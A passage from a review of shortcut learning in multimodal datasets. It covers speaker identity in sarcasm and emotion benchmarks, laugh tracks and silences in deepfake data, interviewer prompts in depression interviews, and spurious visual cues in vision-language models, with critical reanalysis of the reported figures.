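Tests on new actors are also noisier. The pretrained encoder's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across the groups of test actors, compared with 2.7 across random splits. Four actors are a small sample however many clips they recorded, because the relevant sample size is the number of people. *Emotion Recognition from Speech* (2019) used actors 1 to 20 for training, two more for validation and the last two for testing, so one unusual actor could have changed its result a lot.

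Speaker-independent scores can still be high. *Multimodal Self-Attention Network with Temporal Alignment for Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports 89.5% on CREMA-D and 89.3% on RAVDESS with different actors in the training and test sets. Models can evidently learn to recognise acted emotion in people they weren't trained on, but a high score on a random split doesn't show that they have.

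### Sarcastic characters in MUStARD

Base rates matter much more when the clips come from television. In *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)*, Castro, Hazarika and colleagues (2019) built MUStARD from *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory*, *The Golden Girls* and *Sarcasmaholics Anonymous*. Half of its 690 clips are sarcastic. To limit speaker bias, they included non-sarcastic lines by prominent characters such as Chandler and Sheldon. They kept Dorothy from *The Golden Girls*, who is sarcastic in all her clips, so that others could study the bias. In MUStARD++, a later extension, most of Chandler's lines are sarcastic too.

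They tested a support vector machine, a standard classifier for small datasets, on two splits. The speaker-dependent one divides the clips at random into five parts. The speaker-independent one trains on the other three shows and tests on *Friends*. These are the F-scores, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size:

| Input | Speaker-dependent | Speaker-independent |
|---|---|---|
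| Random guessing | 49.8 | 50.4 |
| Text | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 62.7 |
| Video | 67.4 | 53.6 |
| Text and audio | 66.2 | 63.1 |
| Text and video | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| All three | 71.5 | 62.8 |

Video drops from being the best single input to performing little better than guessing. The video features come from an object-recognition network applied to the whole frame and are averaged over the clip. They are well suited to telling characters apart but not to detecting a raised eyebrow. Castro's group suspected that these features had led the model to learn character biases.

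Speaker identity could plausibly explain the model's failure on the *Friends* clips, but the test changes the show as well as the speakers. The clips have different sets, lighting, writers and audiences from the training clips, so a model that had learned to associate a particular living room with sarcasm would also fail. Holding out one character while keeping the rest of the cast in training would test identity more cleanly.

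Castro and colleagues also gave the classifier the speaker's name as an extra input. In the speaker-dependent split, this raised the text model's score from 64.6 to 67.3, so speakers' base rates helped a model without audio or video. The model with text and video stayed at 71.8 (slightly different from the figure above). They infer that it had already learned to identify speakers from the video, which made the name redundant.

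Their supporting evidence for this is weaker than it looks. For the seven most frequent speakers, the proportion of sarcastic clips among the model's correct answers resembled the proportion in the data, but any reasonably accurate model would produce this pattern. Suppose a character has 80 sarcastic clips and 20 sincere ones, and a model that doesn't use speaker identity gets 70% of each right. Its correct answers will be 56 sarcastic clips and 14 sincere ones, the same 80:20 ratio. The errors would be more informative, because a model that has learned that Chandler is usually sarcastic should mistake his sincere lines for sarcasm more often than other speakers'.

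Later results suggest that the gap between the splits depends on the model. *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (2022), which introduced MUStARD++, reports F-scores on the original MUStARD of 74.2 with familiar speakers and 72 with new ones. The difference is about 2 points, compared with nearly 9 between the best models from Castro's group.

Gurjar and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Scale Is All You Need*, held out single characters, using a balanced version of MUStARD++. They report lower scores than when the model had trained on the character being tested, but their figures support this only for Chandler. A model trained and tested on Chandler's lines scored 0.68, while models trained on everyone else scored 0.60 to 0.63 on him. For Sheldon, the model trained on his own lines scored 0.44, and those trained on other people scored higher, at 0.51 to 0.63. Dr House, a deadpan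 character from a medical drama, shows the same pattern as Sheldon (0.44 and 0.50 to 0.58). The comparison is also unfair, because a model trained on one character has little more than a hundred clips to learn from.

Their next experiment removed both Sheldon and House from training. All eight scores rose, by between 0.01 and 0.15, even though the training data no longer included a similar deadpan speaker. These were single runs, so some of the increase may be chance, but the result suggests that learning one person's manner can interfere with understanding someone else's.

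### Film reviewers in MOSI

Sentiment analysis researchers noticed the speaker identity problem early. *Select-Additive Learning* (Wang, Meghawat and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a small training set in which everyone who wears glasses happens to express a negative opinion. A model trained on it may learn that glasses mean negative sentiment.

To see whether real data had this weakness, they tested whether sentiment was independent of identity in MOSI, a collection of 2,199 short segments from 93 YouTube videos, mostly film reviews. A chi-squared test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, so the two are clearly related. This is unsurprising, because each video shows one person, and someone who loved a film will say mostly positive things about it. The p-value shows that base rates of sentiment differ between people, but not by how much, and it doesn't show that any model uses those differences.

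Their remedy, Select-Additive Learning (SAL), starts from a trained network with two parts. One part, g, turns the input X into a list of numbers, and the other, f, turns that list into a prediction. SAL then has two phases:

1. **Selection.** A small network h tries to reproduce the list from nothing but the speaker's identity Z. It minimises ½(g(X) − h(Z))² plus a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero. The numbers it manages to predict are the ones tied to identity.
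2. **Addition.** The final part f trains again on g(X) + h(Z) × ε, where ε is random noise. The noise is strongest in the numbers tied to identity, so f learns to depend on the others.

The training and validation data came from 62 people, and the test data from the remaining 31. SAL raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.2% with words alone, from 58.8% to 61.8% with sound alone and from 57.2% to 63.6% with video alone. With all three inputs, the gain was smaller, from 71.5% to 73.0%, and with sound and video together, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.1%. The model with all three inputs also improved from 61.1% to 66.7% on another YouTube dataset, with 47 new people, and from 53.1% to 57.4% on a Spanish one.

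The test speakers were new in every case, so knowledge of the training speakers' base rates could only have misled the original network. A speaker-independent split stops a shortcut from inflating the score, but a model can still learn the shortcut, which is the problem SAL is meant to fix.

It is less clear that SAL works by reducing reliance on identity. Wang and colleagues measured how distinctly the network's internal representations clustered by person and by sentiment. After SAL, clustering by person became 3% to 13% clearer, and clustering by sentiment 15% to 72% clearer. The network still encodes who is speaking, though it may use that information less. SAL's benefit could also come from adding noise of any kind, since noise often helps small networks to generalise and the experiments did not test equally strong noise in randomly chosen places. SAL may also damage useful evidence.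 If a reviewer smiles throughout a video because she liked the film, her identity predicts the smile, so SAL adds noise to the features that record it.

### Averaging over people

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences*, try to avoid that side effect. In one of their examples from MOSI, three speakers tend to say "but" and "just" when being negative. A model trained on such speakers pays too much attention to these words and misjudges a fourth speaker.

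Their module, SuCI (subject causal intervention), adapts the adjustment formula from the work on background scenes, averaging over the people in the training data instead of over types of scene. The aim is to stop the prediction from depending on which training speaker the current one resembles. In practice, SuCI does the following:

1. A small network condenses each clip's text, sound and video into a description of the speaker. One classifier has to be able to name the person from this description, while the output of another, which predicts the sentiment, should be spread evenly over the possible answers.
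2. The module averages the descriptions of all of a person's clips into a single profile.
3. For each new clip, it computes a weighted sum of all the profiles and adds this to the evidence that the original model uses.

The even spread in the first step is meant to keep sentiment out of the profiles, so that a smile doesn't count as part of someone's identity. However, the published training objective has no term that teaches the second classifier to recognise sentiment. Without that training, the classifier could give even answers whether or not sentiment remained. The third step also has the same weakness as the scene module CCIM, because the original model's evidence passes through unchanged, including any information about the speaker.

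SuCI improved all five models that Xu and colleagues tested on MOSI. Accuracy at telling positive from negative sentiment rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points, averaging just under 1. The paper gives the overall gain as 4.8%, which is the sum over the five models. One point is about seven of the 686 test clips, and the paper does not report variation between runs, so the consistency across models is more persuasive than the size of any one gain.

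The gains from SuCI were larger when models were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Models trained on MOSI and tested on MOSEI, a larger dataset with about 1,000 speakers, improved by an average of 2.0 points, while those trained on MOSEI and tested on MOSI improved by an average of 1.2. Larger gains would be expected if SuCI reduced dependence on particular speakers, although new datasets also differ in topics and recording conditions.

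A further experiment on MOSI replaced the profiles with random numbers, and both models tested did worse than with no module. With profiles from an automatic clustering that ignored speaker identity, one model kept 1.0 of its 1.5-point gain and the other kept 0.4 of its 1.3-point gain. Knowing which clips belong to the same person therefore accounts for 0.5 points of the first model's gain and 0.9 points of the second's.

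### When the speaker is known

People use what they know about a speaker to interpret what that speaker says. A flat "great" may be sarcastic from a friend but not from a stranger, and it would be odd to call noticing this a bias. Castro and colleagues cite several earlier systems that detect sarcasm in text using a user's past behaviour, personality or community as useful context. On this view, a speaker-independent test excludes legitimate information.

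The objection is right about some systems. A personal assistant with one user hears the same voice every day, and learning that user's manner is part of doing the job well, so a score on familiar speakers is relevant. The same score is misleading for a system that answers calls from the public, because most of its callers are new. *Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection Based on Contrastive Attention Mechanism* (2021) uses the speaker-independent version of MUStARD on the grounds that unregistered speakers often appear in video conversations.

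Even so, a random split doesn't match the assistant's situation well. The assistant learns from past recordings and has to interpret later ones, made on other days and about other topics, whereas a random split of RAVDESS lets a model train on one take and be tested on another recorded in the same studio. A better test would train on a user's earlier recordings and test on later ones.

Learning a user's base rates is harder to justify than learning their manner, because base rates in these datasets depend on how researchers collected the clips. Castro's group found many of theirs by searching for phrases like "Chandler sarcasm", then balanced the two classes. Before that, both annotators had marked 98% of nearly 6,000 clips from *The Big Bang Theory* as not sarcastic. Suppose that a user is sarcastic in half of the training clips but only 5% of the time in daily life, and that a certain tone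 is six times as common in their sarcastic remarks as in their sincere ones. A model that has learned both facts from the training clips will put the chance that a remark in that tone is sarcastic at 6/7, or 86%. The correct figure in daily life is 24%, since the odds are (5/95) × 6 = 0.32, so the model would be wrong about three-quarters of the time when it labelled such a remark sarcastic, even though it had learned the user's tone correctly.

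An assistant can also learn about a voice without any labels. The paper behind the pretrained encoder in the RAVDESS comparison reports 75.7% accuracy on new actors with ordinary feature scaling, and 84.3% when each actor's features are scaled by that actor's own average and spread. Baah-Mensah and Owusu count the per-actor scaling as leakage, because the averages include the test recordings. They are right for a call system, which has no earlier recordings of a stranger. An assistant could compute these averages from a user's conversations last month, but it would probably gain less, because the RAVDESS actors express a full range of emotions in equal amounts, whereas most people's recordings are mostly calm.

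A device in a shared home needs to be tested on both familiar and new speakers, because it hears its owners every day and their guests occasionally. Baah-Mensah and Owusu recommend that researchers always publish the two scores together. An average alone could hide the fact that a model does very well on the family but misreads most visitors.

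## Laughter, silence and other recording traces

It is hard to remove a speaker's identity from a clip without also removing evidence of how the speaker feels. Traces of recording or editing, such as a laugh track or a moment of silence, are easier to isolate because an experimenter can often cut them out and leave nearly everything else in place. Removing them therefore gives some of the clearest measurements of shortcut learning in audiovisual data.

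### Three shortcuts in sarcasm clips

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, identify the character, the annotated emotions and canned laughter as shortcuts in MUStARD++, the extended version of the MUStARD sarcasm dataset. They also built MUStARD++R, a version without these shortcuts.

The characters differ in how often they are sarcastic (chi-square statistic 166.7, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁷). With roughly 1,200 clips in the dataset, this corresponds to an association of about 0.37 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the character determines the label), so character is a useful clue but far from decisive. Giving models the characters' names raised the F-score of one earlier model, ABCA-IMI, from 70.9 to 75.2, but lowered that of Wang and colleagues' own model from 76.9 to 75.8.

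The association is much stronger for emotion. Each clip in MUStARD++ has one label for the explicit emotion, which the speaker appears to express, and another for the implicit emotion underneath. For example, when Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* tells someone "you are just glowing", the explicit emotion is surprise and the implicit one is disgust. The two labels differ for 99% of sarcastic clips and 5.3% of sincere ones, which gives a phi coefficient of 0.94. If the classes are equally common, calling a clip sarcastic whenever its emotion labels differ would be right about 97% of the time.

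But this mismatch is between labels that people supplied and is not a cue in the recording. Annotators who realise that Sheldon is being sarcastic will naturally choose an implicit emotion that differs from the explicit one, so giving a model both labels gives it the annotators' answer in another form. This is leakage, because a new recording comes without such labels. A model that infers from Sheldon's voice and face that his surprise is fake, however, is doing what the task requires.

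Training a model to predict the emotions along with the sarcasm isn't a shortcut either, as long as the model has only the recording at test time. Wang and colleagues object that inferring both emotions may be harder than detecting sarcasm directly, which is a reasonable practical concern but not evidence of a shortcut. FIES, an earlier model that used the emotion annotations, improved from 71.5 to 74.3, which is too far below 97% for it to have simply compared the two labels.

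### What trimming the laughter removed

Canned laughter is a cue in the recording itself. It often follows sarcastic lines in MUStARD++ and rarely follows sincere ones. To remove it, Wang and colleagues cut each clip so that it starts with the first spoken word and ends with the last. They then compared the scores of a pretrained speech model, SpeechPrompt v2, on the two versions:

| Clips | F-score | Accuracy | Recall |
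|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.47 | 78.33 | 58.06 |
| Trimmed | 43.59 | 63.03 | 27.87 |

The middle figures appear as accuracy in the paper's text and as precision in its results table, but only accuracy is consistent with the other two columns. All six numbers fit a test set of about 120 clips in which the model detected 36 of 62 sarcastic clips before trimming and 17 of 61 afterwards, with no false alarms either time. On these counts, the model lost about half of its correct detections.

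Laughter is the most likely reason, but trimming also removed everything else before the first word and after the last. This could include a pause, a sigh, the speaker's own chuckle or another character's groan, any of which might be legitimate evidence of sarcasm. Errors in the word timings could also cut off a drawn-out final syllable, where a sarcastic tone is sometimes clearest. But trimming can also miss some of the laughter, since a studio audience may start laughing before the line is over.

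The meaning of the drop also depends on how the model was trained. If it was trained on the original clips and only tested on the trimmed ones, the drop measures its reliance on what was cut. If it was retrained on the trimmed clips, the drop measures how much useful information the cut material contained. The paper's description, that the model was "validated on" both versions, fits either reading. A more direct test would add the same laughter to the end of sincere lines and count how many the model then classified as sarcastic.

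Most other models barely changed. Three earlier methods for combining text, sound and video lost between 0.6 and 1.2 points when laughter was the only shortcut removed. On a test set of this size, one point is about one clip. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which had received the characters' names with the original clips, improved by 3.5 and 1.5 points on the cleaned version. The large drop was in one speech model, so it is weak evidence about sarcasm detectors in general.

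Wang and colleagues also propose a fusion method, MCIB, which they describe as robust to shortcuts. It compresses one modality, x_p, into a shorter representation b, with a second modality, x_a, as support. For the label y, training minimises

I(x_p; b) − λ I(b; y | x_a)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises details of x_p in b, while the second rewards information in b that helps to predict the label beyond what x_a already provides. Laughter helps to predict the label, so nothing in this formula would make the model discard it. MCIB lost 1.2 points when the laughter was removed, at least as much as the three earlier methods. Its score of 75.6 on the cleaned dataset was the best, which is evidence of good fusion but doesn't show that it resists shortcuts.

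### Silence at the start of fake videos

Deepfakes are recordings in which software has altered or generated someone's face or voice. *Circumventing Shortcuts in Audio-visual Deepfake Detection Datasets with Unsupervised Learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2025) found that the fake videos in two widely used datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, start with a very brief silence. A classifier that used only this silence reached an AUC above 98% on both, where guessing gives 50%. Existing detectors did worse after the researchers trimmed the silence.

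In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) measured that loss in more detail. They found the silence in every type of FakeAVCeleb fake that involves a synthetic voice. They built a simple detector, SIMBA, with one network for sound, another for video and a final layer that combines them. They trained several versions, each on all but one type of fake, then tested each version on the missing type with and without the opening silence.

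The effect was largest for real video with a fake voice. These are the AUCs of one version of SIMBA, which learns to name the type of fake and sees consecutive video frames:

| Training clips | Silence kept | Silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting point | 99.98% | 53.69% |
| Random starting points | 93.87% | 92.62% |

With a fixed starting point, the detector fell from nearly perfect performance to near chance when a fraction of a second of silence was trimmed from the videos. Trimming did not make the task impossible, since a detector with the same design still scored 92.62% on the trimmed videos (second row). The training data evidently contained other good cues to a fake voice that the first detector had not learned. This is expected when an easy cue removes most of the error that would otherwise drive learning.

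The result depends on the details of training, and preventing a model from using one shortcut doesn't guarantee that it will learn something better. A version trained with a fixed starting point and widely spaced frames lost only 3.6 points on the same type of fake. When SIMBA was trained on consecutive frames with random starting points, and learned only to label videos "real" or "fake", its AUC on the trimmed videos was just 63%.

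Even a partial imbalance in silence can affect detection. In a newer dataset, DeepSpeak v1, most real and fake videos start with some silence, but two kinds of lip-sync fakes are overrepresented among the videos with the shortest silences. Versions of SIMBA trained on consecutive frames from a fixed starting point lost 4 to 9 points on those fakes when Klemt and colleagues trimmed the silence.

### A cue that detectors may never see

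File size can also separate real videos from fake ones. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) ranked videos by size alone and then by megabytes per second, which corrects for longer videos having larger files. On the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge dataset, the AUC was 70% for size alone and 91% for megabytes per second. On FakeAVCeleb, it was 66% and 86%. On DFDC, size alone was no better than guessing, at 50%, so large files are not a general property of deepfakes.

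This shows that file size predicts the label in two datasets, but not that any detector relies on it. A detector normally receives the decoded images and sound, not the file size. It could still pick up the cue indirectly if whatever made the files larger, such as a second round of compression, also left visible or audible traces. Astrid and Foteinopoulou leave that question to future work.

Their results also show a weakness in a common test for shortcuts, which is to train on one dataset and test on another. A simple classifier using only size and duration had an AUC of 85% when trained on the challenge data and tested on FakeAVCeleb, and 87% in the other direction. A detector that relied on the same production trace could pass such a test without recognising any manipulation.

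### The interviewer's questions

People can leave similar traces when they conduct an interview. DAIC-WOZ is a collection of 189 interviews, with sound, video and transcripts, used to train models to detect depression. An animated interviewer called Ellie asks the questions, while a person in another room chooses what she says from 191 prepared prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on the text of either the participants' answers or Ellie's prompts.

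They used a Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a graph network that relies more on individual keywords. These are the F-scores, averaged over the depressed and control groups:

| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.40. Requiring both versions of the graph network to agree before classifying someone as depressed raised the score to 0.90, then the best published result from text alone.

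Ellie's words are informative because they depend on the participant's answers. If someone reports a diagnosis of depression, the operator follows up with questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". In an interview that Burdisso and colleagues examine closely, the graph network used only four of Ellie's questions and did not use the one about whether the participant had ever had a diagnosis. Ellie may ask anyone that question, but the follow-ups reveal the answer. Most such questions come in the second half of an interview. A Longformer given only Ellie's words from that half still scored 0.84, compared with 0.60 for one given only her words from the first half.

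The comparison covers only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The graph network's scores of 0.85 and 0.88 correspond to five and four mistakes, a difference of one interview. The Longformer's improvement is larger, from nine mistakes to five, but that is still a difference of only four interviews.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ and two other collections. E-DAIC uses a fully automatic version of Ellie, and ANDROIDS contains Italian interviews in which a human interviewer says as little as possible. In the table, P stands for the participant's words and I for the interviewer's:

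| Interviews | Longformer, P | Longformer, I | Graph network, P | Graph network, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Watawana and colleagues used the DAIC-WOZ development set, the same 35 interviews as before, to choose the best version of each model, so the test set is a fairer measure. On the test set, the interviewer's words helped much less. The Longformer did clearly better with the participant's words, and the graph network had only a small advantage with the interviewer's. On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer did better with the interviewer's words, scoring 0.56 against 0.40 with the participant's. The interviewer's words carry information about the label, but their advantage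 over the participant's words isn't consistent.

The 0.98 on ANDROIDS is striking because those interviewers had instructions to say little. The graph network concentrated on questions about family, work and the previous week. This might reflect how the interviewers responded to depressed participants, but if the two groups had different interviewers, a model could also use each interviewer's phrasing to tell the groups apart. Testing on interviewers absent from the training data would help to separate these explanations.

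Whether the follow-up questions are a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. A clinician assessing depression would take a history of therapy into account. But a tool for finding undiagnosed depression would miss many cases if it relied mainly on signs of past treatment. A model that uses the prompts in DAIC-WOZ also benefits from the judgement of the operator who chose them, and it may do worse with an interviewer who asks everyone the same questions.

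### Background sounds in a controlled benchmark

In most of these datasets, researchers discovered the link between a trace and the label after the fact. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) describes a benchmark that deliberately creates the link by mixing foreground sounds, such as coughing, with unrelated background sounds, such as church bells. The benchmark is audio-only, so it tests the same kind of shortcut as the multimodal examples but not how a model combines sound with text or images.

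Each class of foreground sound has four classes of background sound, which play 8 decibels more quietly than the foreground. Annotators rated the mixtures for problems such as a background that drowned out the foreground, and kept 16,378 of the 50,116 clips. The task is few-shot classification, in which a model receives one or five labelled examples of each new class and then classifies other clips.

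Suppose the labelled coughs have church bells in the background and the labelled pig noises have a siren. In a matched test, the new coughs also come with church bells. In a broken test, they may come with the siren, so a model that relies on the background will tend to mistake them for pig noises.

The table shows accuracy with five examples per class for a standard method, prototypical networks, which averages the examples of each class and assigns a new clip to the nearest average. The first row is a small network trained on the benchmark, and the others are large pretrained audio models:

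| Audio model | Matched | Broken | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer convolutional network | 71.9% | 61.2% | 10.8 |
| CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 |
| AST | 95.9% | 87.4% | 8.5 |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% | 80.0% | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7% | 85.0% | 9.7 |

The pretrained models were much more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by similar amounts. Two further experiments support the view that the background itself caused the drop. The drop grew as the background became louder, and also when every background from one class's examples appeared in the test clips of all the other classes.

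Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested foreground sounds with no background. Accuracy was higher than in the broken test but lower than in the matched one, so a familiar background seems to help, and a misleading one seems to reduce accuracy more than having none. Accuracy may also have been lower than in the matched test partly because a clean cough sounds unlike the mixed examples.

They conclude that every method does worse when the pairing is broken, but their results include a few exceptions with one example per class. MAML's accuracy, for example, rose from 52.1% to 53.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With five examples per class, the drops were usually larger. Extra examples that all share the same backgrounds can strengthen a shortcut by making the background look like a more reliable sign of the class.

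The way a method compares clips also mattered. Proto-LP classifies all the test clips together, using their similarity to each other as well as to the labelled examples. With the same four pretrained models, its accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 2.6 points and stayed above 95% in the broken test. According to Abu Ayoub and colleagues, this is because changing the background mostly alters the overall size of the numbers a model uses to describe a clip and barely changes their proportions, so a method that ignores overall size is less easily misled.

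## Incidental cues in large vision-language models

A classifier trained on MM-IMDb or MUStARD can learn a shortcut from the benchmark's own training set, where researchers can count how often a cue occurs with a label. Large vision-language models usually answer a benchmark's questions without having trained on it. They learn from enormous collections of images and text that nobody can inspect in full. They may well have learned to associate umbrellas with rain, but there is no practical way to measure how strong that association was in their training data.

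This makes shortcuts harder to define, because a definition that compares a cue's link with the label in training and in deployment is of little use when the training data is unknown. Researchers instead start with a wrong answer, guess which cue caused it, and check whether removing the cue corrects it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also drop the requirement that the cue be irrelevant. They look for correlations that dominate a model's answer but aren't reliable in general. For example, an umbrella is decent evidence of rain, but a model shouldn't answer "rainy" when the sun is visible.

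Working backwards from a model's mistakes can miss a cue that almost always leads to the right answer, because such a cue causes few mistakes. It can also attribute a mistake to a cue when the cause was something else, such as an object too small for the model to detect.

### Landbirds on land

CLIP and similar models show most simply how a background can become attached to a label. One network turns an image into a list of numbers v, and another turns a caption into a list u of the same length. Training pulls the lists for matching images and captions together and pushes the others apart. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a landbird", and chooses the caption with the highest similarity:

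similarity = v · u / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAGE* that captions leave out much of what an image shows. "A photo of a landbird", for example, doesn't mention the forest behind the bird. If most photographs with that caption show land, the model learns to associate the caption with land as well as with the bird.

For example, suppose each list has two numbers, the first for the bird and the second for the background, with positive values for land and negative values for water. The landbird caption is at (0.6, 0.8) and the waterbird caption is at (−0.6, −0.8). An image of a waterbird in a forest, at (−0.71, 0.71), has a similarity of 0.14 with the landbird caption and −0.14 with the waterbird caption. The model therefore chooses the landbird caption, even though the first number in the image's list correctly indicates a waterbird.

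Ye and colleagues define the bias by two conditions, one of which is p(u | v) ≈ p(u | v, u_s), where u_s is the unmentioned background. Under this condition, specifying the background would barely change how well the caption fits, because the model has in effect already assumed it. But a model that ignored backgrounds would meet this condition too. Their proof that the bias leads to wrong answers also assumes that the correct caption has a probability near zero, which is most of what they set out to prove.

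Their measurements are more convincing. They tested five models on Waterbirds, which places both kinds of bird on both kinds of background, without training any of the models on it:

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 41.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 80.4% | 27.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 88.6% | 27.6% |
| ALIGN | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| AltCLIP | 90.3% | 37.2% |

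Random guessing between two classes is right half the time, so four of the five models did worse than chance on at least one combination of bird and background. A misleading background would explain this, but so would a general preference for one of the two captions. Comparing the same kind of bird on land and on water would distinguish between these explanations. The problem also depends on the cue. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour and gender was the incidental cue, the models averaged 81.1% overall and 75.3% in the worst group.

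Caption wording also affects accuracy. For each image, SAGE chooses the caption template with the widest gap between the highest and lowest similarity from a set of 80. This raised average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 44.9%, although a randomly chosen template reached 40.1%.

### Building a test from mistakes

Many vision-language models that answer in text use a CLIP-type network to process images, so they could inherit its biases. In an early test of this, *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) ran CLIP on images from ObjectNet and several difficult variants of ImageNet. It kept those for which the correct class was missing from CLIP's first few guesses but appeared further down the list, which should exclude many images with wrong labels or no visible object.

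MM-SpuBench has 10,773 images and 2,400 multiple-choice questions, and covers nine kinds of spurious cue, including background, colour, lighting and objects that often appear together. GPT-4V wrote the questions after comparing the correct label with CLIP's wrong labels and listing core and spurious attributes. For a photograph of someone holding a boot in a bathroom, the model must identify the item next to the hygiene products, and the wrong options include "a container for liquids".

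Of the 15 or so models from that period, GPT-4V scored highest, at 80.9%. Five of the six open models built on language models with 7 billion parameters scored between 23% and 34%, where guessing would give 25%. The questions have no matching versions without the misleading cue, so these scores don't measure how much the cue lowers accuracy. A model might choose "container" because of the mouthwash beside the boot, or because it fails to identify which item the question refers to. The second explanation seems more likely for models that barely beat guessing.

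Yang and colleagues used pairs of images with and without the cue to build their benchmark, SpuriVerse:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o examined these errors and attributed 1,717 of them to spurious cues. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each of these cases, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
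4. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

This left 124 cases, each with the original image and the ten synthetic pictures with the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. In one kind of case, a model labels a walking person as skiing because they are holding ski poles.

With only ten pictures of each kind, a model that was right 70% of the time with or without the cue would still show a 30-point drop by chance in about 11% of cases. If three models made independent errors, up to 30% of the cases with no real effect could pass. But 124 of the 194 cases (64%) passed, so most of those 124 probably show a real effect.

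Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including these nine. The last column is for 1,240 other questions drawn at random from the same source benchmarks:

| Model | Original images with cue | Synthetic images with cue | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
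| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

On the original images, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's 15.3% is not a fair measure of the model, because all of those images come from its own mistakes. The gap of 30 to 50 points between the last two columns can't all be attributed to the cue, because the other questions may be easier. The cue-free pictures from the third step would make a better comparison.

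The benchmark also can't show how common such mistakes are. The 194 confirmed cases make up 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors, but the true share could be higher, because the first screening relied on GPT-4o to identify the causes of its own mistakes, and people rejected nearly 90% of its suggestions.

### The same kind of object in unusual surroundings

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) starts from objects instead of mistakes and uses real photographs. For each kind of object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear near it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how confidently it finds each of these things. The experimenters take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and ask a model, in three different wordings, whether the original object is there.

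They do this once with photographs that contain the object, to measure recognition, and once with photographs that don't, to measure hallucination. For each object they report the cue that makes the largest difference. These are the averages for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object:

| Model | Recognition, cue present | Recognition, cue absent | Hallucination, cue present | Hallucination, cue absent |
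|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The recognition gaps are harder to interpret than the hallucination gaps. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or half hidden, which would make it harder to recognise regardless of what the model expected to find there. Those differences can't explain why a model reports a hydrant in a street that has none. Reporting only the strongest of many candidate cues exaggerates the effect of a typical cue, although Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps were larger than a random baseline would produce.

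They also deleted the parts of the image that contained the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO photographs with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The shape of the hole might have revealed the object, but both sets of photographs had holes. The model also answered "yes" for 5.5% of entirely black images, so some of its false reports don't depend on anything in the picture.

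Part of the bias seems to arise before the language model is involved. On HardImageNet, a set of photographs chosen for their strong spurious cues, Qwen2-VL's recognition gap was 5.9 points. Simple classifiers trained only on the output of an image network had an average gap of about 6 points.

### Results for models from 2026

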